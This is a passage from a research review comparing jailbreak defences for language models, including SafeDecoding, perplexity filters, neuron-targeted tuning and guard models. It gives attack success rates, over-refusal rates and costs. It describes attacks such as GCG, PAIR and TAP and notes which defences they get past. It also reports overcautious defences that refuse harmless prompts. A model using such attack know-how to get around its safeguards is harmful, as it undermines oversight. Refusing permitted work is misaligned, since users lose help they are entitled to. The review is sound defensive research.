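| None | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 | 6.38 |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 88% | 88% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Self-examination | 12% | 4% | 12% | 88% | 6.48 | 1.31 |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 70% | 26% | 100% | 5.76 | 5.52 |
| Retokenization | 42% | 76% | 76% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Self-Reminder | 42% | 70% | 48% | 100% | not given | not given |
| ICD | 70% | 80% | 54% | 100% | 6.81 | 3.96 |
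| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 | 6.07 |

SafeDecoding does much better on Vicuna than every other defense except self-examination, which comes close. Self-examination stopped most attacks other than DeepInception and barely lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

On Llama-2, however, self-examination reduced the score to 1.31, close to the bottom of the scale. Xu and colleagues think the model often labelled its own harmless answers as harmful. Self-examination uses the protected model as the detector, so the detector is overcautious if the model is. A separate guard model wouldn't inherit this problem, so the result is weak evidence about detection in general.

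On Llama-2, ICD stopped every attack in all six sets, while 4% of PAIR attacks got past SafeDecoding. But ICD lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.96, so SafeDecoding offers the better balance between safety and helpfulness.

The retokenization results show how keyword judging can mislead. On Llama-2, retokenization seemed to raise DeepInception's success rate from 10% to 40%, but the average harm score fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16. The model was probably giving more answers that were harmless but contained no refusal phrase.

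### NeuronGuard against six other defences

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) used the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B in *NeuronGuard*. They assume that a developer is fine-tuning a model for a particular job and wants it to stay safe. The four jobs were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, recognising grammatical sentences and solving school maths problems.

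Their defence, NeuronGuard, switches off the current safety neurons during training so that other neurons also learn to refuse. They compared it with a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and four other methods:

- GradSafe detects jailbreaks from the gradients that a prompt produces in certain weights.
- CAT trains the model to resist attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens.
- LED edits the layers that seem most important for safety.
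- SafeNeuron freezes the safety neurons and trains the rest of the model.

The five prompt-based attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP and Puzzler. TAP rewords a request repeatedly, as PAIR does, but explores several branches of rewordings. Puzzler gives clues from which the model has to work out the harmful request. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers and averaged each result over ten random seeds.

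The first three columns of figures below show averages over the five attacks for models fine-tuned on film reviews. The last column shows average accuracy across all four tasks and three models.

| Defence | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Falcon3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 83.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | 26.0% | 16.6% | 83.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 20.4% | 24.8% | 18.8% | 73.9% |
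| GradSafe | 11.0% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 79.9% |
| CAT | 12.2% | 18.8% | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| LED | 8.6% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 76.8% |
| SafeNeuron | 4.8% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| NeuronGuard | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 80.1% |

The two methods that use safety neurons, SafeNeuron and NeuronGuard, stopped the most attacks, but neither is neuron-targeted tuning, which trains only the safety neurons. SafeNeuron trains everything except the safety neurons, and NeuronGuard trains LoRA weights while switching safety neurons off. Gao and colleagues didn't test SafeTuning, SN-Tune or NeST, so NeuronGuard's results don't show how well those methods work.

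Much of NeuronGuard's benefit also seems to come from ordinary refusal training. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on refusals without switching any neurons off, the average attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 8.6%, the same rate as with LED. That drop is about two-thirds of NeuronGuard's full improvement. Switching neurons off as well raised the rate slightly, to 10.6%. It helped only when they also trained the model to give similar outputs with and without those neurons.

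This matters for SafeTuning too, which was not compared with refusal training alone. If that training produces most of the improvement on Llama-3.1, it might also have done well on Vicuna.

It is safer to treat the results for the four jobs as one experiment than as four independent tests. The film-review models and the grammar models give 120 pairs of success rates for the five attacks, and 99 of the pairs are identical to two decimal places. Such close agreement is surprising for models with different training, even after averaging over ten seeds.

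The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports success rates for the same answers from two judges, a guard model and one that checks whether the answer fulfils the request. In 17 cases, the two rates differed by at least 5 percentage points, and the guard model gave the higher rate in 16 of them. The largest gap was 58 points. If Llama Guard 3 behaves similarly, some of the answers counted as successes in Gao's table may not be useful to an attacker. This could affect the results for some defences more than others.

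### The same names, different tests

GCG jailbroke undefended Vicuna-7B 100% of the time in Xu's test but only 33% of the time in Zhao's. This is probably mainly because Xu and colleagues optimised their suffixes on Vicuna-7B itself, while Zhao and colleagues reused suffixes made for the larger Vicuna-13B. A suffix made for one model often works less well on others. GCG's 0% success rate against SafeTuning in Zhao's test therefore comes from a much easier test than its 4% against SafeDecoding in Xu's.

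The PAIR results are harder to explain. In Zhao's test, PAIR succeeded less often than in Xu's against undefended Vicuna (66% compared with 88%), but more often against SafeDecoding (16% compared with 4%). Zhao and colleagues write that they made their PAIR prompts from the templates of another attack, GPTFuzz, but also that they used ready-made attack texts from JailbreakBench. The two tests may therefore have used different attacks.

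Results also differ between papers for newer models. GCG succeeded 35% of the time on undefended Llama-3.1-8B in the test by Gao and colleagues. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it never succeeded on the same model. Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned the model first, and the two groups used different harmful requests and judges.

A competing defence can also do badly because of how researchers set it up. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports that SafeDecoding became much weaker and very unstable when the researchers replaced its cautious expert model with their own. In Gao's tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success on Llama-3.1 only from 35% to 27%, but it had stopped most GCG attacks in Lin and colleagues' test on Vicuna.

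Reported losses in usefulness also differ. According to Xu and colleagues, SafeDecoding lowers Llama-2's MT-Bench score by about 5%. In Zhao's test, it lowered the win rate from 58.6% to 36.2%, a relative fall of 38%.

This is partly because the two tests measure different things. A slightly worse answer loses only a fraction of a point on MT-Bench, but on the other test it can turn a narrow win into a loss.

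Extra refusals alone would not explain both results. If SafeDecoding had turned some answers into refusals and left the rest unchanged, refusals on about 6% of MT-Bench questions, each scoring 1, would explain the lower score, but the fall in the AlpacaEval win rate would require refusals on about 38% of prompts.

SafeDecoding sometimes refuses a prompt and then answers it anyway, which may explain some of the gap. A judge choosing between two answers might well reject one that starts with a needless apology, while a judge scoring each answer out of ten might deduct only a little. Neither paper reports how often SafeDecoding did this on harmless prompts.

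### Why did the perplexity filter cost so much?

A perplexity filter either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can lower the win rate only by blocking harmless prompts. Each blocked prompt gets a stock refusal, which will almost always lose to a real answer. The filter would have to block about 56% of the AlpacaEval prompts to lower Llama-2's win rate from 58.6% to 25.9%, assuming that it blocked the prompts Llama-2 would have won and those it would have lost at the same rate.

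The way researchers set the threshold makes so many false alarms possible. Xu and colleagues describe a rule, taken from earlier work, that sets it at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench. The filter then passes all of those requests but may block harmless ones. Most AdvBench requests are complete, conventional sentences, unlike many everyday prompts. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of about 176, measured with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

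The same calculation gives a different result for Vicuna, where a fall from 61.5% to 41.0% implies that the filter blocked only a third of the prompts. But the filter checks the prompt, not the model's answer, so it should block the same prompts whichever model it protects.

Both figures could be right if Llama-2 happened to do especially well on the blocked prompts. If the filter blocked 40% of the prompts, for example, Llama-2 would have to have won 82% of its comparisons on those prompts and Vicuna only 51%, even though their overall win rates were similar. It seems more likely that the two runs differed in some way. For example, the filter's input might have included each model's system prompt and chat formatting as well as the user's text.

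Other figures for the filter are also hard to reconcile. On Vicuna it cut the success rate of random search from 95% to 70%, so it must have blocked at least 25 of the 100 prompts. A stock refusal should get a harm score of 1, and no answer can score more than 5, so the average should be at most 4.0, but Zhao and colleagues report 4.44. All their harm scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they rated only 50 answers per attack. Those 50 may have included few blocked prompts.

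The win rates have a similar problem. With 200 comparisons and ties counting as half, every win rate would be a multiple of 0.25%. Neither 58.6% nor 25.9% is, so either the number of comparisons varied or the researchers averaged several runs.

In Gao's test, by contrast, the filter did not reduce accuracy on any job or model. The prompts for each job in that test have much the same form, which makes false alarms easier to avoid. The filter was also less effective against GCG, with 11% to 18% of attacks getting through. The very low win rates in Zhao's test are therefore better evidence that the filter was badly adjusted than that every detector lowers win rates.

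A perplexity filter is a weak example of a detector. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested detectors on jailbreaks disguised with codes or rare languages. A perplexity filter stopped 28.67% of them, the best of the other existing detectors stopped about 58%, and DecipherGuard stopped 94.05%. Zhao and colleagues showed that SafeTuning beats a perplexity filter, but a good guard model would be much harder to beat.

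### The missing three-way test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a guard model, a decoding defence such as SafeDecoding and neuron-targeted tuning under the same conditions. One reason is that researchers often reuse models and baseline defences from earlier papers. *SafeInt* (2025), for example, reuses Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Its six baselines are SafeDecoding and five of the six defences that Xu and colleagues compared with SafeDecoding.

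Later tests often compare defences from only one or two families. *TERM* (2026) compares its method with two decoding defences and five that steer the model's activations. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails against one another. They argue that guardrails have an advantage over tuning because guardrails leave the model's abilities intact, but their experiments don't compare guardrails with a tuned model.

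Mia and colleagues come closest, with 16 defences that work while the model is running. They used nine attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the final answers in a system that could also use tools. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the researchers checked the verdicts by hand. They measured over-refusal separately, on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. These are some of their results:

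| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% |

SafeDecoding and self-evaluation were almost equally effective, whereas in Xu's test SafeDecoding was clearly ahead of self-examination, a similar method. SafeProbing, which checks during generation for signs that the model has detected harmful content, did far better than either and refused no more harmless prompts than SafeDecoding.

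Prompt Guard, a small guard model from Meta, blocked every attack but also every harmless prompt. This was probably because of a poor threshold or another error in the set-up, so we can infer almost nothing from this result about what a well-adjusted guard model could do. Mia and colleagues did not test neuron-targeted tuning, because they chose only defences that leave the weights unchanged.

Combining results from different papers is a risky way to compare SafeTuning with a detector that reads answers. SafeTuning beat SafeDecoding in Zhao's test, and SafeDecoding beat self-examination in Xu's, so SafeTuning might beat such a detector. On PAIR attacks against Vicuna, self-examination let through 12% in Xu's test and SafeTuning let through 5% in Zhao's, a difference of 7 points. But SafeDecoding's rate differs by 12 points between the same two papers, so the 7-point difference could come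 from how the tests were run.

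## Do the results carry over to other models?

Researchers have compared jailbreak defences mostly on Vicuna and Llama-2. Behrouzi and colleagues ran the broadest test of neuron-targeted tuning, using ten text models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, with about 1 to 15 billion parameters. Their own method, NeST, reduced the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. SN-Tune had reduced attack success rates to between 2% and 4.5% on three chat models in its developers' tests, but its average in the broader test was 50.4%, worse than with no defence.

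### NeST on ten text models

The plain harmful requests in NeST's training set came from WildJailbreak, which also contains disguised versions. Behrouzi and colleagues tested NeST on 1,000 of the disguised prompts, which use tricks such as role-play and indirect wording. An attack counted as successful if the guard model Qwen3Guard labelled the answer unsafe and the answer contained no explicit refusal.

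They gave the same training data to two alternatives. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and rank-1 LoRA adds the smallest matrices that LoRA allows. They also tried circuit breakers, first with the published training data and then with extra WildJailbreak prompts. As a check, they repeated the test with 1,000 prompts from another collection, JailBreakV-28k, and repeated the original test with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. These are the average success rates:

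| Defence | WildJailbreak | JailBreakV-28k | Llama Guard 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| NeST | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Circuit breakers, published data | 27.1% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Circuit breakers, extra prompts | 61.9% | 53.1% | 26.0% |
| SN-Tune | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |

NeST's rate barely changed on the second collection. That collection is a useful check because the training requests and the first test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, so familiarity might partly explain why the tuned models did well.

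When scored with Llama Guard 3, NeST's lead over LoRA shrank to half a percentage point, and LoRA did better on four of the ten models. On Qwen3-4B, NeST stopped every attack by Qwen3Guard's scoring, but 11% succeeded by Llama Guard's.

The LoRA runs also don't seem to have all used the same settings. LoRA trained 18.8 million parameters on Qwen2.5-14B but only 1.8 million on Qwen3-14B, which is about the same size. The fairest comparison is on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, where LoRA trained 0.5 and 0.6 million parameters and NeST trained 0.4 million. By Qwen3Guard's labels, 19.2% and 17.8% of attacks got past LoRA on these models, compared with 0.6% and 1.3% for NeST. But by Llama Guard's labels, LoRA did better on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1.9% of attacks getting through compared with 8.1% for NeST.

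Circuit breakers trained on their published data prevented about two-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but adding the extra prompts made all ten models less safe than with no defence. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers mainly suppress the harmful behaviour seen in training. That could explain why the defence was weak, but not why it made the models less safe. If the extra prompts came paired with refusals, the training may have disrupted refusals instead of harmful answers.

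NeST refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, so it doesn't simply refuse everything. But both these prompts and NeST's harmless training examples came from Natural Reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how NeST handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Why did SN-Tune do so badly?

Harder prompts probably explain part of the gap. Yiran Zhao and colleagues found that circuit breakers let through 3% to 10% of attacks on chat models. In Behrouzi's test, circuit breakers let through 27.1%, so that test seems harder for published defences in general.

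But harder prompts can't explain why SN-Tune raised the success rate on seven of the ten models. On Phi-4, for example, it rose from 25.2% to 56.1%. The models' age isn't a good explanation either, because SN-Tune made both Gemma models less safe, and they came out shortly before Llama-3-8B, on which it had worked well.

Behrouzi and colleagues list the data and number of training passes for every method except SN-Tune, so its training may have been very different from NeST's. If they followed the original recipe, SN-Tune used 50 refusals, while NeST used about 20,000 examples. If they used the larger set for SN-Tune, they departed from a recipe known to be sensitive to the amount of training.

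The parameter counts suggest that the neuron selection was different too. For eight of the ten models, SN-Tune trained as many parameters as 500 neurons per layer would contain. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and 16 × 500 × 2,048 is 16.4 million, which is the paper's figure. With the published method, the number of neurons should vary from layer to layer, and it came to only 2,329 in the whole of Llama-3-8B, where 500 per layer would give 16,000. On Phi-4-mini, one of the two models that don't fit the pattern, SN-Tune trained 599 million parameters, or 16% of the model, while the published method selects less than 1%.

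The results also depend on the judge. With SN-Tune, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 67.6% when measured with Qwen3Guard and 2.4% with Llama Guard. The undefended model's rate fell less, from 69.4% to 28.7%. SN-Tune therefore did almost nothing for this model as measured with Qwen3Guard, but worked better than NeST as measured with Llama Guard.

A separate research group couldn't reproduce SN-Tune's near-zero rates, which is decent evidence that the method is hard to apply to a new model. But it is weak evidence against training safety neurons, because the baseline may have differed from SN-Tune as its developers designed it.

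### Does it matter which neurons are trained?

Full fine-tuning does not select safety neurons, yet it did as well as NeST on the same examples, so the training data were enough to produce nearly all of the improvement. The clear benefit of selecting neurons is that NeST trains only 0.4 million parameters on average, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

To find out whether the choice of neurons also improves safety, researchers need to train an equal number of random neurons on the same data as a control. This control is missing for both SN-Tune and NeST. The only such test found is in *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that accept images and sound as well as text.

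They selected feed-forward neurons much as SafeTuning does, with the same 3% cut-off and the same subtraction step. They did this separately for text, images and sound, and kept only the neurons selected for all three. They then used LoRA to train these neurons, which hold about 0.05% of the weights, on refusals that the model itself had written after a safety reminder.

Their comparison used two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5. Omni-SafetyBench combines text, images and sound, and Lingua-SafetyBench pairs images with text in several languages.

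| What they trained | Omni, Qwen | Omni, VITA | Lingua, Qwen | Lingua, VITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.1% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 33.7% |
| Random neurons | 21.0% | 17.9% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| Selected neurons | 4.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| LoRA on the whole language model | 8.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| All weights | 7.3% | 7.0% | 18.9% | 20.2% |

Training random neurons produced 22% to 38% of the improvement that came from training the selected ones. So refusal data helps somewhat whichever neurons are trained, but in these models most of the benefit depended on which neurons were trained.

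Tuning only the selected neurons also worked better than full fine-tuning, which wasn't the case for NeST. The amount of data could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues had only 472 jailbreaks for each kind of input, while NeST had about 10,000 harmful requests. When examples are scarce, full fine-tuning may fit the model to the details of those examples, and training only a few relevant neurons could prevent this. With plenty of examples, the restriction would matter less.

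Random neurons are a weak control here, as they were in SN-Tune's switching-off test. So the experiment shows that it matters which neurons are trained, but it doesn't show that they have to be safety neurons.

### Images, sound and video

Behrouzi and colleagues also tried NeST on four models that accept images, and turned some of the jailbreak prompts into pictures of text. The jailbreaks' average success rate fell from 55.3% to 1.1%. On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model they tested, 84.2% of the picture prompts worked before tuning and none worked afterwards. Turning a written prompt into a picture is a fairly mild change, though, since the model can read the text and then process much the same request.

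Yu and colleagues ran a harder test with video, which they had not used to choose or train their neurons. On prompts from Omni-SafetyBench that combined text and video, attack success fell from 33.4% to 6.2% on Qwen and from 27.8% to zero on VITA. But the jailbreaks they trained on came from the same benchmark. On a separate video benchmark, attack success fell only from 30.6% to 16.6% on Qwen and from 33.7% to 22.7% on VITA. A new set of prompts seems to have weakened the defence more than a new kind of input did.

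The same paper comes close to the three-way comparison that is missing for text models. Its baselines include ECSO, a form of self-examination, and Immune, which reweights the next-token probabilities. The figures below are from Lingua-SafetyBench, which was not a source of SafeNexus's training data:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 33.7% | 43.9% |
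| ECSO (self-checking) | 27.2% | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| Immune (decoding) | 20.6% | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| SafeNexus (neuron tuning) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

Neuron tuning worked best on all three models. The order of the other two methods depends on the model, and self-checking gave Qwen almost no protection. SafeNexus is the only one of the three methods that used jailbreaks in training, and a dedicated guard model might have done better than self-checking.

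### After further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the new training data are harmless. A defence may therefore not carry over to the next version of the same model.

RSN-Tune, the variant of SN-Tune that leaves out foundation neurons, is meant to preserve safety through later training. When the models were then trained on maths problems, it kept Mistral's harmful score close to its starting level of 36 but prevented only about a third of the damage to Llama-2's safety. It had little effect on maths performance. Llama-2 solved 26.2% of the problems with RSN-Tune and 26.5% without it, and Mistral solved 63.2% with it and 63.4% without.

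A more direct idea is to lock the safety neurons during later training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored every single weight by how much the model's refusals depended on it, froze the highest-scoring weights, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. (They call these weights "neurons", though most researchers use the word for a whole row or column.) The model then received plain harmful requests:

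| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on only ten examples. With 50 or more, the model answered at least 85% of harmful requests even when two-thirds of its weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. If so, freezing any set of safety neurons won't secure a model, because training can bypass them without changing them. The experiment covers only one model and uses a list of refusal phrases to judge its answers.

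NeST instead restores safety after fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues tested it on ten fine-tuned variants of their text models, including a medical adviser, a financial model and several versions for other languages. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 53.8%. The worst case was a version of Phi-4-mini for reasoning in Chinese, where the rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. They reused the neurons and groups that NeST had found in each original model, trained new updates for them, and reduced the average rate to 0.8%.

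This shows that a list of neurons can stay useful after a model has changed, but not that NeST's protection would survive later fine-tuning, because the safety training came last. NeST was also not compared with full fine-tuning or LoRA on these variants. The results cover only attack success, so it is unclear whether the medical model's advice is still as good.

### Other languages

Yiran Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30% of the safety neurons found in one language were also found in another, and the researchers conclude that safety doesn't transfer between languages. When Li tested the same detection method, the neurons found with different collections of harmful prompts overlapped far more, so the low overlap between languages probably isn't due only to the method's instability.

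*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports more transfer across languages. Amplifying the activations of English safety neurons led models to give fewer harmful answers in several other languages too. The effect varied, and languages with little training data shared fewer safety neurons with English. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Liang's group looked only at feed-forward neurons and selected them by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts.

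Amplification makes a neuron's response stronger but can't correct a response that is wrong to begin with. Liang and colleagues therefore edit the weights of the safety neurons so that a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali produces roughly the activations that its English version would. They calculate the change in the weights, ΔW, directly, without any training steps, by minimising

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

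$X_{\text{low}}$ holds the inputs that the layer receives for harmful prompts in the weaker language, and *D* is the gap between the neurons' current responses and the English target. The first term closes that gap, the second penalises any effect on $X_{\text{safe}}$, the inputs from harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. The method also restricts ΔW to a low rank, because there are few examples and a more flexible change could fit noise.

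They tested the edit on 313 plain harmful requests, which they had machine-translated into seven languages. The table shows the number of unsafe answers before and after:

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

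The edit roughly halved the unsafe answers in Japanese on the Llama models and reduced them by more on Qwen. It reduced them much less in Bengali, and in Hebrew they rose slightly on both Llama models. Compared with MPO, an existing method that trains models to behave consistently across languages, the edit prevented more unsafe answers on both Llama models but fewer on all five Qwen models. The tests used plain requests, so they don't show how well the edit would work against jailbreaks in Bengali or Hebrew.

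### SafeDecoding on weaker models

SafeDecoding's developers also tried it on two more ordinary chat models, Guanaco and Falcon, and on Dolphin, which has had no refusal training. Attack success changed as follows, judged by refusal phrases:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 98% → 18% | 98% → 10% | 72% → 6% | 100% → 2% |
| Falcon | 90% → 8% | 82% → 0% | 72% → 12% | 96% → 0% |
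| Dolphin | 96% → 24% | 98% → 40% | 82% → 64% | 100% → 100% |

The method carries over well to Guanaco and Falcon, although counting refusal phrases overstates its success against DeepInception on Guanaco. It is a poor defence for Dolphin, which still answered 66% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak. The reductions in attack success on Dolphin may also be overstated, because the defended model was tested on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts made for Llama-2.

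Dolphin's result makes sense because SafeDecoding amplifies a model's existing tendency to refuse, and Dolphin has very little. Changing the weights may work better for such models, since SN-Tune greatly reduced attack success on base models in its developers' tests.

SafeDecoding normally needs a separate cautious expert for each model. But a single shared expert, based on Vicuna and trained on refusals from several models, protected Vicuna, Llama-2 and Guanaco about as well as their own experts did. On Guanaco, GCG succeeded 20% of the time with the shared expert and 18% with Guanaco's own. All three models belong to the Llama family and share a vocabulary. SafeDecoding can only combine probabilities for tokens that the expert and the protected model both have, and the shared expert was not tested on Falcon, which has a different vocabulary.

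### Lightweight defences on newer models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open-weight models but tested defences on only two, with 20 prompts per model. Half the prompts used role-play, and half disguised the request with codes, misspellings or other languages.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
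| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| Self-Reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| "Perplexity filter" | 50% | 45% |

Self-Reminder looks far better here than it did on Vicuna, where most role-play attacks got past it. This version tells the model to refuse harmful requests whatever the persona or encoding, so it names the tricks used in the test. Paraphrasing seems to work on one model and backfire on Mistral, but the increase on Mistral is only two prompts. The perplexity filter scores a prompt by features such as special characters and mixed alphabets, not by its perplexity, so its failure isn't evidence about real perplexity filters.

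The judging is a bigger problem. Niloy and Rahaman counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer was long enough and contained no phrase from a list of refusals, but the list recognised only straight apostrophes. In the main test of 250 prompts per model, at least 49 of the 102 jailbreaks counted as successful against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals with curly apostrophes. When a language model judged the answers instead, the overall success rate against Llama was 18.4% rather than 40.8%. A defence that only changed how the model worded its refusals could have produced part of the drop from 45% to 5%. Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional, which may still overstate how reliable they are.

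### Models with closed weights

The developer of a closed model can use any of these defences, but its customers are mostly limited to those that work through the ordinary interface, such as guard models, reminders and SmoothLLM.

A shared expert would let customers use SafeDecoding without fine-tuning a copy of the protected model. They would still need the protected model's next-token probabilities, control over the first tokens of its answer and an expert with the same vocabulary. Neuron-targeted tuning requires access to the model's activations and weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Yeo and colleagues did with GPT-4.1-mini, but they don't normally give the access needed to choose which neurons to train.

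Neuron-targeted tuning appears to have no published results on frontier commercial models. The largest model used to test SN-Tune, SafeTuning, NeST and SafeNexus is Gemma-3-27B, which anyone can download. By contrast, Anthropic has tested its classifiers and probes on its own commercial models.

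## What does each defence cost?

Developers may have to train a defence and update it when the model or the rules change. It can also slow down or add computing to every answer, and refuse harmless requests. Most of the work in neuron-targeted tuning comes at the start, while a guard model uses computing every time it checks a prompt or an answer. Which of the two is cheaper depends largely on how busy the service is and how often its developers replace the model.

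### Training

SN-Tune trains much faster than circuit breakers. Yiran Zhao and colleagues report that SN-Tune took 2 to 4 minutes on the three chat models, while circuit breakers took 23 to 43 minutes. On the three base models, SN-Tune took 2 minutes and circuit breakers took 21 to 35.

The difference probably comes more from the amount of training than from the choice of neurons. SN-Tune makes one pass through 50 documents, while the standard recipe for circuit breakers runs for up to 150 steps. Freezing most of the weights saves less time than one might expect, because every training example must still pass through the whole model.

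The same results list 27.5 to 34.1 million parameters for circuit breakers and zero for SN-Tune. SN-Tune does train some of the model's existing parameters, so the zero seems to mean that it adds none. If each of the 2,329 safety neurons in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, one for each entry in the model's vectors, SN-Tune trains about 9.5 million parameters.

Behrouzi and colleagues counted trained parameters instead, averaged over their ten text models. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. The last column below is an estimate of the memory these averages need, at four bytes each.

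| Method | Parameters trained | Memory for Adam's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,616.5 million | 61 GB |
| SN-Tune, as Behrouzi and colleagues ran it | 115.8 million | 0.9 GB |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3 million | 0.2 GB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 33 MB |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 3 MB |

By these figures, NeST trains about 17,700 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, though the paper's introduction gives the ratio only as "more than 5,800". This saves memory, which could make it possible for a small team to tune a model at all.

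NeST trains 17,700 times fewer parameters, but this saves at most about a third of the arithmetic. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it: one part for the forward pass, one for sending the error signal back through the layers, and one for working out how to change each weight. Freezing nearly all the weights removes most of the last part, but NeST still needs the other two.

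This makes NeST's choice to train one update per group of selected neurons look odd. Giving every selected neuron its own update raises the average number of trained parameters from 0.4 million to 5.3 million and lowers the attack success rate from 1.1% to 0.3%. Behrouzi and colleagues prefer the grouped version because it is more efficient. But 5.3 million parameters is still less than a thousandth of the average model tested, and Adam's averages for them would need only about 42 MB. Most developers would presumably accept that to stop almost three-quarters of the attacks that still succeed against the grouped version.

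Finding the neurons takes work too. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning in NeuroBreak, the software for inspecting safety neurons, took 40 to 55 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 60 to 62 seconds for one with 70 billion. Those times exclude the search for the neurons, because the software had analysed them beforehand. They also exclude the time experts spent using the software, which was 60 to 90 minutes per session in the case studies.

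### Time for each answer

SN-Tune, SafeTuning and NeST change weights that the model already has, so the tuned model runs exactly as fast as the original. Defences that work while the model is answering usually slow it down. Xu and colleagues measured the average time per token with each defence and divided it by the time without one:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88 | 0.88 |
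| Self-Reminder | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| ICD | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Retokenization | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Self-examination | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.80 | 2.15 |

The perplexity filter made the model faster, probably because of the choice of test prompts. Xu and colleagues used 10 prompts from each of six attacks and 20 harmless prompts, so 10 of the 80 were GCG prompts. The filter blocks these before the model starts writing. If a blocked prompt takes almost no time, the ratio of time with the filter to time without it should be 70/80, or 0.875. Real users rarely send GCG suffixes, so the filter would add a little time on ordinary traffic.

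SafeDecoding's extra work comes at the start, when the expert model processes the prompt and helps choose the first two tokens. The percentage slowdown is therefore smaller for longer responses. A service that gives one-word answers about long documents could see a much larger slowdown than 3% or 7%.

Xu and colleagues say they left out defences that at least double the time per token, but they included paraphrasing, which does so on Llama-2. SmoothLLM would be an obvious candidate for exclusion, because it needs roughly ten times the computing when it uses ten altered copies of each prompt.

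### Delay and memory of guardrails

Wang and colleagues measured how much longer a user waits for a complete response when a guardrail protects Llama-3-8B. On harmless prompts, most of the guardrails they tested added no more than about half a second.

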